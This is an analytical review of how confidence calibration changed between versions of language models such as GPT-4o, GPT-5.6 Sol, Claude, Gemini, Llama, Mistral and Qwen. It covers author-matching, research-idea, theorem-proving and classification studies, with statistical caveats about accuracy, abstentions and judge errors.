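|---|---|---|
| Scored sessions, three matches each | 42 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 63% |
| Mean confidence | 86% | 64% |
| Confidence gap | +0.60 | +0.01 |
| Sessions with 0, 1 and 3 correct matches | 24, 11 and 7 | 4, 16 and 20 |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | −0.273 | −0.015 |

Lee tested the difference in accuracy and found p = 2 × 10⁻⁹. That test treats every match as independent, although two correct matches in a session force the third to be correct. A chi-square test on the session scores gives p of about 0.00002, so the difference in accuracy is still clear for these three texts. Lee did not test the change in the confidence gap.

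About two thirds of that change comes from accuracy, which rose by 38 points, and a third from confidence, which fell by 22. If GPT-5.6 Sol had kept GPT-4o's confidence of 86%, it would still be overconfident by 23 points.

The gap of +0.01 also makes GPT-5.6 Sol look better calibrated than it is. Its confidence had no detectable relation to whether a match was correct, so a user could not have used it to tell good matches from bad ones. This is still an improvement on GPT-4o, which was more confident when it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was also close to its accuracy only with this prompt. In the other three conditions combined, it was underconfident by 9 points, with about 70% of its matches correct and an average confidence of about 61%.

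Abstentions complicate the comparison further. GPT-4o never declined to answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, 12 of them when the prompt said that the texts were from a community-college biology final. In the 21 scored sessions left in that condition, GPT-5.6 Sol got 54% of the matches right, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. If the 12 refusals count as failures, its accuracy drops to 34%, and most of its lead disappears. The reason given in some refusals was that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text, so these refusals may reflect a general policy on guessing personal traits rather than low confidence in these particular matches.

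GPT-4o's overconfidence also depends on the question format. In another condition, the models divided 100% among the three authors for each text. The entropy of GPT-4o's answers, which measures how evenly it spread the probability, averaged 1.34 bits out of a maximum of 1.58. With three options, an average entropy that high limits the average probability of its top choice to about 62%. Its accuracy was 34%, so it was overconfident by at most 28 points instead of 60. A comparison that used only this format would have shown a much smaller improvement between the two versions.

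### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on research ideas

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but its results do not show which is better calibrated. The models read short descriptions of published studies and guessed which of four tiers each study's journal belonged to, so chance accuracy is 25%.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 in March 2026 at high reasoning effort. It was one of 11 models that judged 120 management studies, and their average accuracy was 31.1%. The researchers had no token probabilities for these models, so they measured calibration only for GPT-5.5, which they ran in May with reasoning turned off. Across eight fields, GPT-5.5 had an average accuracy of 32.4% and an average ECE of 0.626. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about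 95%.

The ECE of 0.626 describes GPT-5.5's token probabilities, so comparing it with a stated confidence from GPT-5.2 would mix two different measures.

An evaluator could compare GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 by using the agreement between a model's repeated answers as its confidence. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about each study eight times and released the models' predictions. The evaluator could use those answers for GPT-5.2 and ask GPT-5.5 about each study eight times at the same reasoning effort.

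### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Each model stated its confidence while writing a proof. Three GPT-5.5 judges then read the proof, which passed if at least two accepted it. The paper measures calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and pass rate across bins, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

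| Version and reasoning effort | Pass rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 10.8% | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 15.6% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 18.1% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 1.8% | 2.5 |

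GPT-5.6 Sol passed more often than GPT-5.5 and had a lower calibration error at both effort levels the two versions share. The error fell much more at extra high effort (14.8 points) than at high effort (5.6 points). Moving from GPT-5.5 at extra high effort to GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort would give an operator the highest pass rate, but would reduce the error by only 8.3 points.

Each configuration was run once, and the study did not test the differences in calibration. With about 40 proofs in a bin and a pass rate of 15.6%, chance moves a bin's pass rate by about 6 points. The error of 4.3 points is therefore no larger than we would expect from a perfectly calibrated version. The errors of 17 and 19 points are too large to be chance, so GPT-5.5 was almost certainly miscalibrated.

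Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest errors in the table, but it also proved the fewest theorems. Yang and colleagues warn that these errors are consistent with a model reporting a confidence near its low pass rate, and do not show that it can recognise the few proofs that pass. Only about 8 of the 398 proofs passed, a rate of 2%, so a model that reported a confidence of 0 on every proof would be off by only 2 points on average. An evaluator would need the AUROC to find out whether Opus 4.8 gave the passing proofs a higher confidence than the rest, and with so few successes even that would be very uncertain.

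The study measures calibration against the judges' verdicts, so their mistakes affect the results. If they reject a correct proof, a version that was rightly confident in it looks overconfident. One of the researchers checked 10 accepted proofs and found all of them correct, which is some evidence against false acceptances but not against false rejections. When Opus 4.8 judged proofs from the study's main comparison, the number of theorems that each configuration proved at least once in five runs changed by between −6 and +2. The pass rates therefore changed only slightly, but the study did not recompute the calibration errors with the second judge.

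### Tests across versions of open models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the only paper here that tested changes in calibration between versions. The researchers asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to answer up to 200 questions on each of eight classification tasks and to state their confidence from 0 to 10. They ran paired t-tests on ECE and on the correlation between stated confidence and the token probability of the chosen answer.

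| Upgrade | ECE | p | Correlation with token probability | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.197 to 0.234 | 0.058 | 0.057 to 0.126 | 0.028 |
| Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.258 to 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.125 to 0.116 | 0.741 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 0.204 to 0.209 | 0.537 | 0.114 to 0.129 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 0.144 to 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.340 to 0.218 | 0.0006 |

Only the first Mistral upgrade changed ECE significantly. The change remained significant after Holm's correction for the four ECE tests, but not after a correction for all 12 tests in the comparison, which also include tests of the average distance between stated confidence and token probability. ECE rose slightly in the other three upgrades, but those results are consistent with either no change or a modest one.

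The clearest changes were in the spread of the models' stated confidence. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the standard deviation rose from 1.16 to 1.32 on the 0–10 scale. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base models, it fell from 1.23 to 0.71. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability rose in the Llama models and fell in the Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that gives nearly every answer the same score cannot express that it is surer of some answers than others.

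Qwen's ECE barely changed with the upgrade, but an operator who accepts answers above a threshold would have had fewer distinct levels of confidence to work with. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the upgrade made no difference. It is unclear whether Qwen3 also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the correlation is with the model's own token probabilities, not with whether its answers were correct.

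Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, a wider spread went with a higher correlation, but also with a larger distance between stated confidence and token probability. The type of training mattered more for ECE than any of the version updates. ECE averaged 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in models tuned to follow instructions, a difference of almost 10 points, compared with 5.4 points for the Mistral update. Comparing versions therefore requires models with the same type of training.

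### Which gains survive the accuracy objection?

The published accuracies allow a partial answer for the Claude and Gemini versions. The table shows each change in the Brier score minus the part due to outcome variance. The remainder is the combined change in calibration and resolution, and negative values are improvements.

| Upgrade | Accuracy (points) | Brier score | From outcome variance | Remainder |
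|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | +7.2 | −0.042 | −0.030 | −0.012 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | +1.5 | −0.046 | −0.008 | −0.038 |
| Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +13.0 | −0.068 | −0.037 | −0.031 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.8 | −0.038 | +0.007 | −0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | +13.3 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.041 |

The evidence of better calibration is strongest for Opus 4.6. Its accuracy was only 1.5 points higher than Opus 4.5's, but its ECE was 7.2 points lower. Each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by about one point at most, and only when a version is overconfident, but Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Higher accuracy therefore explains little of the improvement, though a different prompt could change the result.

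Sonnet 4.6 also improved for reasons other than accuracy, which fell slightly. But its ECE fell by only 0.014, about as much as it varied between runs. If the calibration errors were about the same size at every level of confidence, the calibration term fell by 0.110² − 0.096² = 0.003, which leaves about 0.042 of the improvement for resolution. Sonnet 4.6's confidence would then separate right answers from wrong ones much better than Sonnet 4.5's, with nearly the same calibration.

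In the other three upgrades, accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points. The remainder does not settle whether the newer versions were better calibrated, because higher accuracy can also shrink an overconfident version's calibration term. The published averages are not enough to apply any of the accuracy controls described earlier.

Higher pass rates probably explain only part of the improvement in calibration from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs. At extra high effort, the pass rate rose by 4.8 points and the calibration error fell by 14.8. If the additional passes were spread evenly over all levels of confidence, they would explain at most 4.8 points of that fall. At high effort, they would explain at most 2.0 points of a 5.6-point fall. The main doubt is whether a second run would give similar calibration errors, since they vary so much between effort levels.

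GPT-5.6 Sol did report lower confidence on author matching, but its confidence remained uninformative. The Mistral result can't be judged either way because the table of version tests lists no accuracies. If Mistral v0.2 was about 5 points more accurate than v0.1, that alone could explain the fall in ECE.

Records for individual questions would resolve most of these doubts. Lee has released the raw outputs, so anyone can check the author-matching results session by session. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep their questions private so developers can't train on them, but they could publish each version's confidence and outcome by question number without revealing the text. Readers could then run a paired test of every upgrade in the table and check whether Opus 4.5 was really less well calibrated than Opus 4.1.
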